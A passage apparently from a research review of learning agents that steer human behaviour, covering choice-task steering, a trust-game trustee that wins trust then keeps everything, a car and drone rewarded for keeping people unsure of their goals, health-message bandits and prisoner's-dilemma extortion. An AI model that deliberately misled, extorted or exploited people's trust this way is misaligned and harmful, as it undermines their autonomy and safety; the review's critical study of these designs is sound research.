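| Responsive, optimised for CATIE | Q-learning program | 52% |
| Second network, trained for Q-learning | Q-learning program | 73.4% |
| Second network, trained for Q-learning | network fitted to people | 58.1% |
| Second network, trained for people | Q-learning program | 55.2% |
| Second network, trained for people | network fitted to people | 76.4% |
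| Second network, trained for people | people | 70% |
| RaCaS | people | 69.8% |

RaCaS had the highest score in a competition with more than 3,000 participants. Its two versions scored 70.4 and 69.2 per cent, clearly ahead of the fixed schedule that Shani-Narkiss and colleagues compared them with. RaCaS and the trained network were never tested on the same group of people, so the tie between them is only approximate. Even so, the size of an effect on people does not show where the effect came from. The designers of RaCaS wrote its method of influence by hand, while the network of Dezfouli and colleagues learned its own because its reward measured influence.

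The success of RaCaS doesn't prove that people value patterns for their own sake, because its rules also hide the other option's rewards, which makes the target more rewarding in participants' experience. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues describe this as a loop in which people who rarely try an option rarely see it produce a reward, and so try it even less. Comparing RaCaS with a schedule that hid rewards in the same way but followed no pattern would show how much the pattern adds.

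The participants lost a little by being steered. Those who faced RaCaS collected about 25 rewards on average, no more than they would have got by choosing at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly averaged 28, and the rest 24.6. Each reward paid only a cent, so few people had much reason to search harder for rewards.

Few of these results apply directly to an ordinary partner, who can't set the reward for each of someone's options or hide what the unchosen option would have given. The four rows of the table in which a schedule was tested on a different kind of chooser from the one it was built for are more widely relevant. Their scores are all close to chance, although the same methods worked well on the intended kind of chooser. If an agent trained on simulated partners fails to influence people, it may be because the simulation was wrong, and people may still be easy to influence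 in some other way.

Dezfouli and colleagues also tested an agent that controlled the task rather than the rewards. People saw 350 symbols, one at a time, and had to press the space bar for the common symbol but not for the rare one, which appeared a tenth of the time. The agent chose only the order of the symbols and had no information about how the person was doing. It had trained against a network fitted to 770 people who saw the symbols in random order. Those people made 9.5 errors on average, compared with 11.7 for the 139 who saw the agent's order. The agent put more of the rare symbols late in the session, when people in the original data had made more mistakes on them, but still spread them out, since a cluster would have made people more careful.

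The researchers excluded anyone in either group who made 32 or more errors, which may have removed some of the people the agent affected most. Also, an agent that sets the order without regard to the person is more like someone writing a difficult exam than a partner.

### A manager for a shared pool

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, gave an agent control over the income of a whole group. Four players depend on a pool that starts at 200 units. In each round a manager divides some or all of the pool among them, and each player chooses how much of their share to keep and returns the rest. Returned units grow by 40 per cent, but the pool is capped at 200. A player earns the most in any one round by keeping everything. If all four do so after the manager has handed out the whole pool, nothing is left and the game ends.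 To refill a pool of 200, the players have to return about 71 per cent of it (1/1.4), which leaves about 57 units per round to keep between them.

The agent played the manager, and its reward was the total that the players kept over the whole game. Koster and colleagues compared it with managers that followed a fixed formula:

player i's share = w · R/4 + (1 − w) · R · cᵢ/Σc

R is the size of the pool and cᵢ is the amount player i returned in the last round. When w is 1, everyone receives an equal share, so a player can keep everything and still benefit from what the others return. When w is 0, each player's share is proportional to the amount they returned. A player who returns nothing then receives nothing, has nothing to return in the next round, and is permanently excluded.

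The researchers first recorded several hundred games in which people played under different values of w, and trained recurrent networks to imitate the players. The agent learned by managing these simulated players. Then 160 groups of people each played 40 rounds, with 40 groups under each of four managers. Under equal shares, 5 per cent of games lasted to the end. With w at 0.5, 30 per cent did, always with all four players still active. Under proportional shares, 60 per cent lasted, but never with all four players active. Under the trained agent, 65 per cent lasted, more than half of them with all four players active. Players under the agent kept about 150 per cent more in total than under proportional shares, and divided it more evenly. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one person has everything, was just over 0.2 under the agent and just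 under 0.4 under proportional shares.

The agent cut off players who returned nothing, usually for one to five rounds, and then brought them back with a generous offer. It divided the pool more equally when the pool was full and more strictly when it was low. Koster and colleagues found that the agent's offers predicted players' returns in the same round better than players' earlier returns predicted the offers, and they conclude that the agent coaxed people into contributing. Part of that pattern may be automatic, because players can't return more than they received.

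To check this account of the policy, the researchers wrote a simple rule that imitates it, in which w is (R/200) to the power of 22. This makes shares almost proportional until the pool is nearly full. With 180 units in the pool, w is about 0.1; with 190 it is about 0.3, and with 200 it is 1. In a second experiment, this rule and the agent did equally well on total surplus, and both did better than proportional shares. Earlier simulations had given the same result, even though the simulated players had never encountered the new rule before.

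The researchers then retrained the simulated players on 453 further groups, including groups that had played under the successful managers, and used these simulated players to train a new agent. The new agent produced a larger surplus than the simple rule when tested with people, but the surplus was shared less equally. People still preferred the rule and found it fairer and easier to understand, though the comparison was not quite even. Players under the rule had read an explanation of how it worked, while those under the agent had read only that the manager aimed to make everyone as much money as possible.

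The simulated players predicted people's behaviour better here than the fitted network did in the choice task. Their results overlapped closely with those of the 160 groups on surplus, equality, the number of active players and the survival of the pool. In simulation, games under the first agent lasted 271 rounds on average, compared with 105 under proportional shares, but this forecast is still untested because the people in these experiments never played a game that long.

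In a final experiment, groups played three games in a row with the same manager. The surplus grew from the first game to the third under the new agent and shrank under proportional shares. So the agent's effect persisted as people gained experience with it, at least over three games in one sitting.

People's contributions changed, and the agent's reward increased with them. But the comparison managers were fixed formulas, not the same learner trained on one round at a time, and a formula written by hand had much the same effect. The agent also had more power than most partners, because it held the group's entire income and players had no other manager to turn to. The findings are therefore more relevant to someone who distributes grants or quotas than to a teammate.

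### A partner that repays to be trusted

In the third experiment by Dezfouli and colleagues, the agent was one of two players in an established laboratory game. A person, the investor, received 20 units in each of ten rounds and could send any number of them to the agent, the trustee. The experimenters tripled what the investor sent, and the trustee returned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the tripled amount and kept the rest. A human trustee would have the same choices, so the result applies more readily to an ordinary partner than the results of the choice task do.

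To build the simulated investor, the researchers had 232 people play with a trustee that repaid at random. People generally invested more after a larger repayment. Because the repayments were random, this was an effect of the trustee's behaviour on the investor's next choice, rather than a result of generous trustees happening to meet trusting people.

The researchers trained one agent to earn as much as possible over the ten rounds and tested it on 209 people. The agent repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply. If a person invested very little in the early rounds, it returned as much as 75 per cent to encourage them. In the last round it returned nothing. It earned significantly more than the random trustee, though slightly less than it had earned from the simulated investor.

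Apart from the experiments with artificial partners, this is the clearest example so far of an agent that accepts a loss now for a gain later. If each round counts as one interaction, we can predict how a myopic control would behave without running an experiment. Every unit the trustee repays reduces its earnings for that round, so an agent trained on single rounds would learn never to repay. The agent can only have learned to make early repayments because they affect later investments, as the random repayments had already shown. It is less clear how much of the agent's extra income came from that effect, because a trustee can also earn more from the same investments by repaying less, and no group of people faced a trustee that never repaid.

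The agent could easily have learned the wrong strategy from the simulated investor, which was modelled on people who had met only random repayments, never a trustee that won their trust and then exploited it. The agent still profited from real investors, which suggests that they reacted to such a trustee much as the model predicted, at least over ten rounds with each unit worth a cent.

The researchers trained another agent to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible, and tested it on 155 people. It too began with high repayments. If an investor sends only 4 of their 20 units, they keep 16 while the trustee has 12 at most, so no repayment can make the round equal. The agent therefore had to raise investments before it could equalise earnings. Its later repayments were in proportion to what people invested, and the gap between the players' earnings was smaller than with the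 random trustee or the one that maximised its own income. In the opening rounds, an investor would have had little basis for distinguishing this agent from the income-maximising one, because both repaid generously to win larger investments.

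## What happens to influence when people meet the same machine many times

The trustee that Dezfouli and colleagues trained played ten rounds with each person and never played with them again. A commuter might meet the same make of self-driving car every day for years, and could learn how it behaves and how to get around that behaviour. Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, came closer to that situation by having the same people meet the same car 36 times.

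### A car that plans to slow people down

Participants drove a simulated car on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout, and met an autonomous car 12 times in each setting. They earned points for making progress, staying on the road and avoiding collisions. The autonomous car's reward rose as the person slowed down, so the two rewards were opposed, except that a collision lowered both.

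The car planned its moves rather than following a learned policy. It treated each encounter as a separate Stackelberg game with itself as the leader. For a given sequence of steering and acceleration, it calculated how a driver trying to score the most points would respond, and it chose the sequence whose predicted response gave it the highest reward. On the highway, for example, it might merge in front of the person because it predicted that the person would brake. Its model of the driver stayed the same from the first encounter to the last.

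Online, 45 people watched an animation of the start of each encounter and chose from a menu whether to yield or pass. Another 10 people drove in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, and the researchers measured how far they got. By the end, the online participants passed the car more often than they had at first, except at the roundabout, where the change was not significant (p = 0.25). They had rarely yielded there to begin with, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way, so the car had little influence to lose. The simulator drivers got farther in their last encounter than in their first in all three settings.

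People who drive a simulator 36 times might get farther simply because they handle it better. To rule this out, the researchers had the 10 drivers practise in each setting without the autonomous car until they reached expert-level scores. The online participants didn't have to handle a car, so this explanation doesn't apply to them. But practice on an empty road doesn't teach people to drive near another car, and people may have become bolder around any car that starts ahead of them. A comparison group that met a car that wasn't designed to slow them down would have shown how much of the change was a response to the influence.

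The driver and the car act at the same time, but the car plans as if the driver waits to see what it does and then chooses the best response. A driver who has seen the merge before can speed up before it begins, in effect becoming the leader, and the car then has to hold back to avoid a crash.

The study does not test whether learned shaping lasts, because the car ignored later encounters when it planned and never trained on any. A learning agent whose reward fell as drivers adapted would have had reason to try something else, as RILI could in the game of tag. The study does show that people changed both their strategy and the way they responded to the car within a dozen encounters in each setting. That is a problem for any policy that stays fixed after training, unless its training partners adapted in the same way. Dezfouli and colleagues' trustee might have done worse over fifty rounds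 than it did over ten.

### Planning for drivers who adapt

The planner that Sagheb and colleagues proposed in 2025 uses their model with two hidden variables, the person's strategy z and their way of responding φ. With s for the visible situation and a_R and a_H for the robot's and the person's actions, the model is

a_H = π(s, z)

z′ = g_s(s, a_R, a_H, z, φ)

φ′ = g_l(s, a_R, a_H, φ)

where a prime marks the next value. The robot's action appears in both of the lower equations, so a merge that works today can also bring forward the change in φ that makes later merges fail. A planner that takes both into account may leave the driver alone in an encounter where the older car would have merged.

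The planner assigns a probability to each possible value of z and φ. When the driver brakes, it raises the probability of the values that made braking likely and lowers the probability of the others. To choose an action, the planner samples from these possibilities, simulates how the drive might continue under each, and looks for the action with the highest average total reward. The simulations include what the robot would learn along the way, so an action can be worth taking for the information it provides. For example, the robot might edge towards the next lane to see whether the driver makes room.

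Sagheb and colleagues first tested the planner on a simulated driver that began by responding to the car, started to lead once the car had merged in front of it in more than three of the last six encounters, and went back to responding after a crash. Over 100 encounters, the planner held this driver back more than the Stackelberg car did and had fewer collisions. However, the planner had a considerable advantage because its φ represented whether the driver was leading or responding, which was exactly how the simulated driver changed. For real people, a designer has to guess which changes φ should represent.

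For robots that have to react at once, the researchers also derived a one-step version. Here z stands for what the person is trying to achieve, and φ for what the person believes the robot is trying to achieve. The planner assumes that it will learn everything hidden two time steps from now, which leaves it only one update of its beliefs to consider. Its objective becomes

Σ r(s) + λ H(φ_next)

The sum is the ordinary task reward. H is the Shannon entropy, which measures the person's uncertainty about the robot's goal. It is zero when the person is sure of the goal and highest when every possible goal seems equally likely. The designer sets λ, the weight of the entropy bonus. The robot earns extra reward for actions that keep the person unsure of its goal.

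The bonus comes from the 2022 paper by Sagheb and colleagues. They acknowledge that designers usually want robots to reveal their intentions, but write that to keep their influence "robots may *mislead* humans". The person is meant to be unsure whether the robot's goals include avoiding a collision. As with SILI's reward for a stable partner, the designers chose this form of influence themselves.

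The researchers tested the bonus on five kinds of simulated driver. Two were imitations of the people in the driving simulator, one trained on their first four highway encounters and the other on their last four. The bonus slowed all five kinds more than the plain Stackelberg plan did. The second imitation is a sensible test because by the last four encounters, people had already adapted to the old car. But neither imitation could adapt to the new car, so testing for lasting influence required real people.

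### A drone and a second car

In the first such test, 11 people walked back and forth across a room, fetching blocks to build a tower, while a drone flew across their path. The drone earned more reward the faster it moved forward. If a person insisted on going first, it backed up to avoid a collision, and the researchers measured failed influence by the time it spent reversing. Each person had 25 crossings with a Stackelberg drone, which always gave way at the same distance, and 25 with a drone that had the one-step bonus. The bonus made the second drone switch at random between giving way early and giving way only when the person was very close, and it spent significantly less time reversing than the Stackelberg drone.

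That measure depends partly on the drone's own rule. A drone that gives way only at close range will reverse less often, even if people walk exactly as before. The crossings where it gave way early would increase reversals, but the two effects need not cancel out. A third drone that always held out until the person was close would have separated the effects of boldness from those of unpredictability. Mun and colleagues used an assertive but predictable robot for this purpose, but only with drivers they had programmed.

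The statistics also make the result look more certain than it is. The main test has 327 degrees of freedom, which implies 328 independent pairs of measurements, but the 11 people made only 275 crossings with each drone, and crossings by the same person are hardly independent. The drone study is weak evidence that influence fades. The Stackelberg drone reversed for longer in the last eight crossings than in the first eight, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.09).

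For the second test, Sagheb and colleagues went back to the driving simulator with 20 new people. Each person met each of three cars 30 times on the highway and 30 times at the intersection, for 180 encounters in all. One car used the Stackelberg plan. Another used the same plan with a small random amount added to every action, to check whether any unpredictability would be enough. The third used the full planner.

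All three cars slowed people down at first. Over time, people found ways around the Stackelberg car and the noisy one, but the full planner could still cross the intersection ahead of the person in the end. Averaged over all encounters, people made less progress against the full planner than against the other two cars, and the full planner earned more reward. The significance tests compare these averages, again treating each encounter as separate evidence. They don't test whether the full planner's influence faded more slowly; the evidence for that comes from the plotted results and example drives.

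The noisy car is a useful but limited control. Adding small random amounts to the steering and acceleration makes a merge wobble, but people can still see that it is a merge. Participants rated the full planner's car as harder to predict than the noisy one. The result shows that jitter isn't enough to match the planner, but we still don't know whether a car that picked at random among several whole manoeuvres, with no model of how people adapt, would have done as well.

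The study also lacks a version of the planner that optimized only for the current encounter. The Stackelberg car has a shorter horizon but also a cruder model of the driver, so the experiment can't show that planning for later encounters explains the planner's success. As for shaping, people changed their driving and the car gained. The planner updated its estimates about each person, but no training had rewarded it for changing people.

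### The cost of keeping people unsure

Participants scored fewer points when the planner succeeded. After each car, they rated whether it was predictable and whether they had changed their driving in response to it. They reported changing their driving more with the full planner than with either of the other cars. The researchers treat this as confirmation that the influence worked, but drivers could equally say the same of a car that demands constant attention. The researchers did not ask whether people trusted the car, found it tiring, or would want to share a road with it.

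Unpredictability did not lead to more crashes in the simulator. At the intersection the full planner had fewer collisions than the other two cars, and on the highway it had about as many as the noisy one. But the only penalty for a crash there was lost points. The one-step bonus in particular works by leaving people in doubt about whether the machine will avoid them. The designer intends for them to respond by waiting, but outside the simulator, someone who wrongly guesses that the machine will stop could be hurt, and so could a passer-by whom nobody meant to influence.

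The doubt may also be hard to maintain. If the drone always backs up before it touches anyone, a person who has crossed its path a thousand times has good reason to keep walking, however erratically it flies. The experiments stopped at 25 crossings and at 30 encounters per setting. A designer could prolong the doubt by letting the robot actually hit people, but then it would no longer be safe.

### Health prompts over weeks and months

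People had a reason to get around the car and the drone, because they lost time or points by yielding. People who sign up for a programme to walk more presumably want it to work. If a machine's influence on them fades, this is more likely because they stop noticing the messages.

Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2025), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)*, randomly assigned 13,463 Fitbit users to four groups for 60 days. One group received no messages. The others received one a day from the same collection, on subjects such as the benefits of walking or how to plan a walk. Messages were chosen at random for one group, by a fixed rule based on a survey of what kept each person from exercising for another, and by a learning program for the last. The program chose among six themes and two times of day, using information about the person and their recent activity,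 and kept learning during the trial. The exact wording within each theme was random, to keep people from getting used to the messages.

The researchers analysed 7,711 people who had been averaging fewer than 8,000 steps a day and had enough data in every month. The table gives the extra daily steps taken by the group whose messages the program chose, relative to each person's earlier level.

| Compared with | Month 1 | Month 2 |
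|---|---|---|
| No messages | 296 | 210 |
| Random messages | 218 | 147 (not significant) |
| Messages from the fixed rule | 238 | 135 (not significant) |

The advantage was smaller in the second month in every row. The random and fixed-rule messages had no significant effect in either month, so the benefit seems to have come from the program's choices rather than from simply receiving messages. None of the researchers' four primary comparisons was significant at two months. The comparison with no messages was significant, but it was not one of the four.

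A second analysis followed the effect day by day and found no significant decline, but its estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large one. The program's estimated effect was 208 steps at the start and shrank by 0.6 steps a day, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a loss of 3.4 to a gain of 2.2. Over 60 days, that range runs from losing nearly the whole effect to adding 132 steps to it. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026) report the same figures in the journal version, accepted in August 2026, and describe long-term retention as a challenge.

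The program's reward was the change in a person's steps over the 24 hours after each message. The program was a contextual bandit, a simple form of reinforcement learning that tries to choose the best action for the present situation, without crediting that action with later rewards. If each day counts as one interaction, the training was myopic, because it rewarded a message for its effect on that day's walking and gave no extra reward for building a lasting habit. The trial can therefore show whether such influence lasts, but it provides little evidence about what a program trained to make it last would do.

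Longer trials have been much smaller. In *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*, Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024) followed 60 people with diabetes for six months. Adjusted adherence over the six months averaged 13.6 percentage points higher among people who received daily texts chosen by a learning program than among those who received none. Because this is an average, the effect could have been strong at the start and absent by the end.

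In *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues (2024) tracked a learning agent's influence on 168 people with diabetes and symptoms of depression over 24 weeks, and the influence appeared to grow. The agent, a bandit algorithm, chose daily texts to raise the next day's step count. Daily steps rose by an estimated 3.6 each day among people who received its choices, compared with 0.35 among those who received random texts and 0.81 among those who received only a weekly question about their mood.

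| Estimated daily steps | Start | After 24 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Texts chosen by the program | 3,197 | 3,803 |
| Random texts | 3,698 | 3,757 |
| Weekly mood question only | 3,480 | 3,616 |

The end figures follow from the estimated starting levels and trends. The program's group began lowest and finished only slightly ahead, so much of its gain was catching up. The differences at the start were not significant, but a group that happens to begin below its usual level will tend to rise whatever messages it gets. The analysis fitted a single straight line to each group, so a rise in the first two months followed by a plateau would look like steady growth. It also allowed people to differ in how much they walked but not in how fast their walking changed, which probably makes the trends look more certain than they are. Among the people recruited online, who were most of the sample, the trends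 in the three groups did not differ significantly.

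## How people respond differently from simulated partners

Most of the agents described so far learned by playing with simulated partners. These partners followed their rules exactly, responded in one of a few ways, accepted whatever terms gave them the highest reward, and had no opinion of the agent. People differ from them in all these ways. Some of these differences make people harder to shape, and others make them easier to shape.

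### Imprecise play

Xie and colleagues had planned for at least ten people to play air hockey against LILI. Pandemic restrictions kept them away from their robots until mid-June, and a pilot then showed that the policy wasn't ready. LILI often blocked with the edges of its paddle, and people's shots were too inexact for that. The researchers therefore scored only the myopic version and plain soft actor-critic against a person.

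One expert practised for ten minutes and then took 40 shots against each policy. Myopic LILI blocked 29 of them and soft actor-critic blocked 18, or 45 per cent, almost the same as its 44 per cent against the robot. The 11-block difference between the policies is probably not luck, but it comes from one person and one trained copy of each policy. The expert also followed the robot striker's rule of aiming away from the last block, so the trial tested the policies against human aim with the robot's tactics.

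The agent's ability to predict shots carried over to people better than its ability to influence them. To block a shot, the agent only needs to know roughly where the puck will go, so a few centimetres of error matter little. But LILI had relied on the exact point where the puck met the paddle to steer the striker, and human error shifts that point. Xie and colleagues expected that training against a noisier robot would fix the problem. Such training might also have taught the agent to stop steering this way, if the bonus for blocks on the left no longer made up for the missed pucks. Influence that works through larger actions, such as a week of gentle braking, should depend less on precision.

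### Different people, different rules

None of the 300 or so partners that RILI met in one pursuit game responded to what it did. To find partners of a different kind, Parekh and Losey asked people in an online survey how they would move around the circle to escape. They grouped the answers into four rules:

- If the agent finished closer to you, move 60 degrees counterclockwise.
- Move to a random point in the quarter of the circle opposite the place where the agent finished.
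- Move to the point directly opposite the agent.
- If the agent finished on the right, go to the far left of the circle; otherwise go to the far right.

When programs that followed these rules replaced the old partners, the rewards of RILI, LILI and SILI all dropped. All three kept learning, and over 1,000 interactions RILI's reward rose back towards the oracle's, while LILI and SILI recovered only to the level of soft actor-critic. The results are averages over the four rules, so they don't show whether RILI performed poorly with one of them.

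RILI's adaptation is encouraging because all of the new partners responded to the agent and none of the old ones had. But 1,000 interactions is more than any person played in the game of tag, and the programs followed their rules throughout. People's actual behavior is also likely to be less tidy than the rules they describe in a survey. The third rule is an exception, because people behaved exactly that way in the first trials of tag.

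Variety can also hide patterns from anyone who builds a single model of the average person. Sundvall and Dyson (2022), in *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement*, had 40 people play rock-paper-scissors against a computer that chose at random. The players also looked close to random as a group, but in the low-stakes rounds, 31 of the 40 had at least one habit that showed up in a statistical test, such as changing their move after a win. With nine tests per person, false alarms would be expected for at most 18 people on average. Some habits were opposites, with 13 people tending to change their move after a win and 6 tending to repeat it. A simulated partner fitted to everyone's choices at once, with no way of telling people apart, would miss much of this, and an agent trained on it would learn to treat people as unpredictable even though many are predictable.

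The same players also learned to exploit a predictable computer. It followed a fixed pattern in 70 per cent of rounds and chose at random in the rest, so a player who knew the pattern could have won about 80 per cent of the time. The players won 49 per cent of rounds, compared with 33 per cent against the random computer. They learned to do this within blocks of 90 rounds, even when winning meant dropping a move that had just succeeded. If an agent influences people in a consistent way, they could learn that pattern too.

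### How extortion works on a partner who wants only payoff

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, worked out how to extort another player with a fixed rule that looks only at the last round. They called such rules zero-determinant strategies, after the mathematics of their proof. An extortionate one enforces

P_I − P = χ(P_II − P)

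Here P_I and P_II are the long-run average payoffs of the extortioner and its partner, and P is what each gets when both defect. A player's surplus is its payoff minus P. The extortioner chooses a value of χ greater than 1. If χ is 3, its surplus is three times its partner's, however the partner plays.

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, give a proof that needs no determinants. Take the usual payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when only one player defects. An extortioner with χ at 3 can play as follows:

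| Last round | Extortioner's surplus | Partner's surplus | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next | Change from its last move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | 9/13 | −4/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | −1 | 4 | 0 | −13/13 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7/13 | +7/13 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column counts cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. In every row, the change equals the extortioner's surplus minus three times the partner's, divided by 13. Over a long game the changes average out to zero, because the extortioner's move always stays between 0 and 1. The surplus terms therefore average out to zero too, so the extortioner's average surplus is three times its partner's, whatever strategy the partner uses.

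A partner who cares only about payoff will give in to an extortioner and cooperate, because always defecting earns it 1 point per round and always cooperating earns it 1.91. Full cooperation gives the extortioner 3.73, since the partner can raise its own surplus only by raising the extortioner's three times as much. The split also depends on how fast each side adapts. In the evolutionary simulations of Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, neither of two populations could extort the other when they adapted at the same speed, but when one adapted more slowly, it ended up with more than 90 per cent of the surplus.

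### People who refuse the bargain

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, tested this on 60 students. Each played 60 rounds against one of four programs. Two were extortionate, with χ at 3 or 1.5. The other two were generous. They used the payoff for mutual cooperation as their baseline, instead of the payoff for mutual defection, and bore the larger share of the loss whenever the pair fell short of it. The students knew they would face the same opponent for many rounds, but not that it was a program. Each point was worth 10 euro cents, according to the reanalysis of the data in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*.

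The programs' probabilities determine what each would earn in a long game if the person always cooperated, and how much more the person would earn by always cooperating than by always defecting. All figures are in cents per round.

| Program | Person's gain from cooperating | Program's earnings if the person always cooperates | Program's actual earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 9.1 | 37.3 | 19.2 |
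| Mild extortion | 15.4 | 33.1 | 20.8 |
| Mild generosity | 14.3 | 30.0 | 23.5 |
| Strong generosity | 7.7 | 30.0 | 23.7 |

The ranking of the four programs reversed when they played real people. Strong extortion earned the least, although someone who had tested the programs on payoff-maximising partners would have chosen it. Each extortioner still earned more than the people who played it, as the equation requires, but it took a large share of a small surplus.

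People cooperated in 34.2 per cent of rounds with the extortioners and 67.7 per cent with the generous programs, although the money at stake was similar. With the generous programs, cooperation rose from 53 per cent in the first ten rounds to 76 per cent in the last ten. With the extortioners, it rose from 30 to 40 per cent, which was not a significant change. A third of the people who faced an extortioner never cooperated in the last ten rounds.

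Hilbe and colleagues describe this as costly punishment. When people cut their cooperation with the strong extortioner by 10 per cent, they lost 1.1 cents per round and the program lost 2.9. The researchers note that this ratio of about 2.6 is typical of experiments in which people pay to punish each other. But the program's rule fixes the ratio at about 3 whatever people's motives, so the ratio is not evidence that they wanted to punish.

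Reciprocity is a simpler explanation that could account for most of the gap. Across the experiment, people cooperated 81.1 per cent of the time after the program had cooperated and 22 per cent after it had defected. A simulated person who followed only these two probabilities, ignoring fairness and money, would cooperate in about 37 per cent of rounds with the extortioners and about 63 per cent with the generous programs, not far from the real figures. This calculation is rough, because the two probabilities average over people who played quite differently. Still, reciprocity would protect people from extortion even if they didn't recognise it. Fairness may also have played a part, since more than half of the participants said afterwards that a concern for equality had affected their decisions.

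People may also have had too little chance to learn which choices earned them the most. Hilbe and colleagues doubt this, since the generous programs were just as complicated and people learned to cooperate with them. But the benefit of cooperating was easier to discover with the generous programs. They cooperated first and sometimes tried again after both players had defected, so even a cautious person found out that cooperation was worthwhile. The extortioners opened by defecting and never cooperated after a round of mutual defection, so someone who waited for them to cooperate first would never see them do it.

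### When extortion works on people

In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) repeated the experiment with 256 students and the two strong programs. They varied the length of the game and whether people knew they were playing a computer.

| | 60 rounds | 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| People were not told | Generosity earned more | Generosity earned more |
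| People knew it was a computer | No significant difference | Extortion earned more |

When people played 500 rounds and knew their partner was a computer, the extortioner averaged 2.94 points per round and the generous program 2.26. People's cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56 per cent in the first 100 rounds to 76 per cent in the last 100, much as it did with the generous program. In the last 60 rounds the extortioner averaged 3.13, more than it would have earned from constant mutual cooperation. The people who played it behaved roughly as the theory predicts, but by the payoff equations they averaged about 1.65 points per round, compared with about 2.75 for people who played the generous program and cooperated about as often.

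Neither condition was enough alone. People who didn't know they were playing a computer were still holding out in the 500-round game, so lack of time can't fully explain their resistance. Wang, Zhou and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine. People may also see no point in resisting a computer, since refusing to cooperate makes sense as a way of changing an opponent's mind. Resistance was in fact pointless in this experiment because the program's rule never changed. Against an agent that keeps learning, holding out might earn better terms later, so giving in because "it's only a computer" could be a mistake.

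None of these programs shaped anyone in the full sense, because researchers had written their rules in advance.

People can extort each other too, with mixed success. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that players tried to get more than their partners in every version of the game, but succeeded only where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other versions, the attempt destroyed cooperation. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, players who behaved like extortioners earned less from the game itself than generous players did, and came out ahead only when they received a 10-euro bonus for outdoing their partners. The partners kept defecting at their own expense, but this didn't make the extortioners more cooperative.

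People resist extortion less when the other side has more power. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, one player interacted with two others and could have one of them replaced, which made refusing to cooperate a poor threat for those two. Thirteen of the 29 players in the more powerful position became extortioners. They cooperated in 37 per cent of rounds, while their partners cooperated in 59 per cent. The extortioners earned 27.1 cents per round and their partners earned 16.1. Players in the same position who did not extort earned 22.1.

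### What people believe about the machine

The students who gave in to a known computer changed their behaviour because of a label. Labels also affect how people treat machines that cooperate. In 2021, Jurgis Karpus and colleagues reported that people expected an AI partner to be as cooperative as a human one, but took advantage of its cooperation more often than a human's, which they called algorithm exploitation. Simulated partners don't show this effect, because they respond only to the agent's actions.

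A follow-up, *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, compared about 600 people in Japan with about 600 in the United States. Only the Americans cooperated less with AI agents than with people, so algorithm exploitation is not universal. The same paper cites evidence that machines can get people to cooperate in repeated games when those people are unsure whether their partner is human. A machine that relies on goodwill may therefore have more influence if people don't know it is a machine, which gives its designer an awkward incentive to hide that fact.

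*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports that people made choices that lowered payoffs in all five of its games when they knew their partner was an AI. One was a coordination game, in which players need to match their choices and nobody gains by exploiting anyone, so wanting to profit from a machine doesn't fully explain these choices.

A machine's behaviour can offset the effect of being labelled a machine. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, 1,152 students in China played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with language-model agents replacing human partners in most treatments. Agents that acted fairly drew as much cooperation as people did, but selfish and altruistic agents did not. The result for altruistic agents fits the idea that people take advantage of a machine that never objects. Partners changed every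 round, so the experiment measured cooperation at first meetings and did not test whether an agent could influence a person over repeated ones.

People may also try to shape the machine in return. Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool studied this in 2024 with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. People who knew their answers would train an AI to make proposals changed those answers to teach it to be fair, even when they would never benefit from the training themselves. Many continued to answer this way in a later session that trained nothing. A simulated partner built from such answers would model people who are trying to teach, and who may hold out for more than people usually do.

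Finally, a person who dislikes the experience may leave, whereas a simulated partner returns for every interaction. *Game AI Not Fun?* (Ito, 2026) combined 25 comparisons from nine studies and found that people enjoyed competing against computers less than against other people, by an average of 0.63 standard deviations, which is medium to large. Enjoyment is only an indirect sign of whether someone will keep playing, though a few of the studies measured whether people chose a rematch. An agent that accepts a loss now in return for a later gain will not recover that loss from people who leave early.

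### Checking simulated people against real ones

Researchers can test a simulated partner before relying on it. Collins, Juvina and Gluck (2016), in *Cognitive Model of Trust Dynamics Predicts Human Behavior*, published a simulated player's predictions before collecting data from people. They then had 320 people play two games of 50 rounds each against simple programs. Each person played the prisoner's dilemma twice, chicken twice, or one of each, and the programs differed in strategy and trustworthiness.

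The simulated player learned from its payoffs and from patterns in the other player's moves. It also tracked trust, which it carried from the first game into the second. It predicted people's behaviour better than five versions without trust did. Collins and colleagues argue that trust is partly a response to how the other player has behaved and partly a gamble that an untrustworthy player will improve. That gamble matters with an extortioner, since someone has to cooperate first to escape mutual defection. The researchers conclude that trust is needed to explain behaviour even towards a machine. That goes a little too far, because the participants believed they were playing another person.

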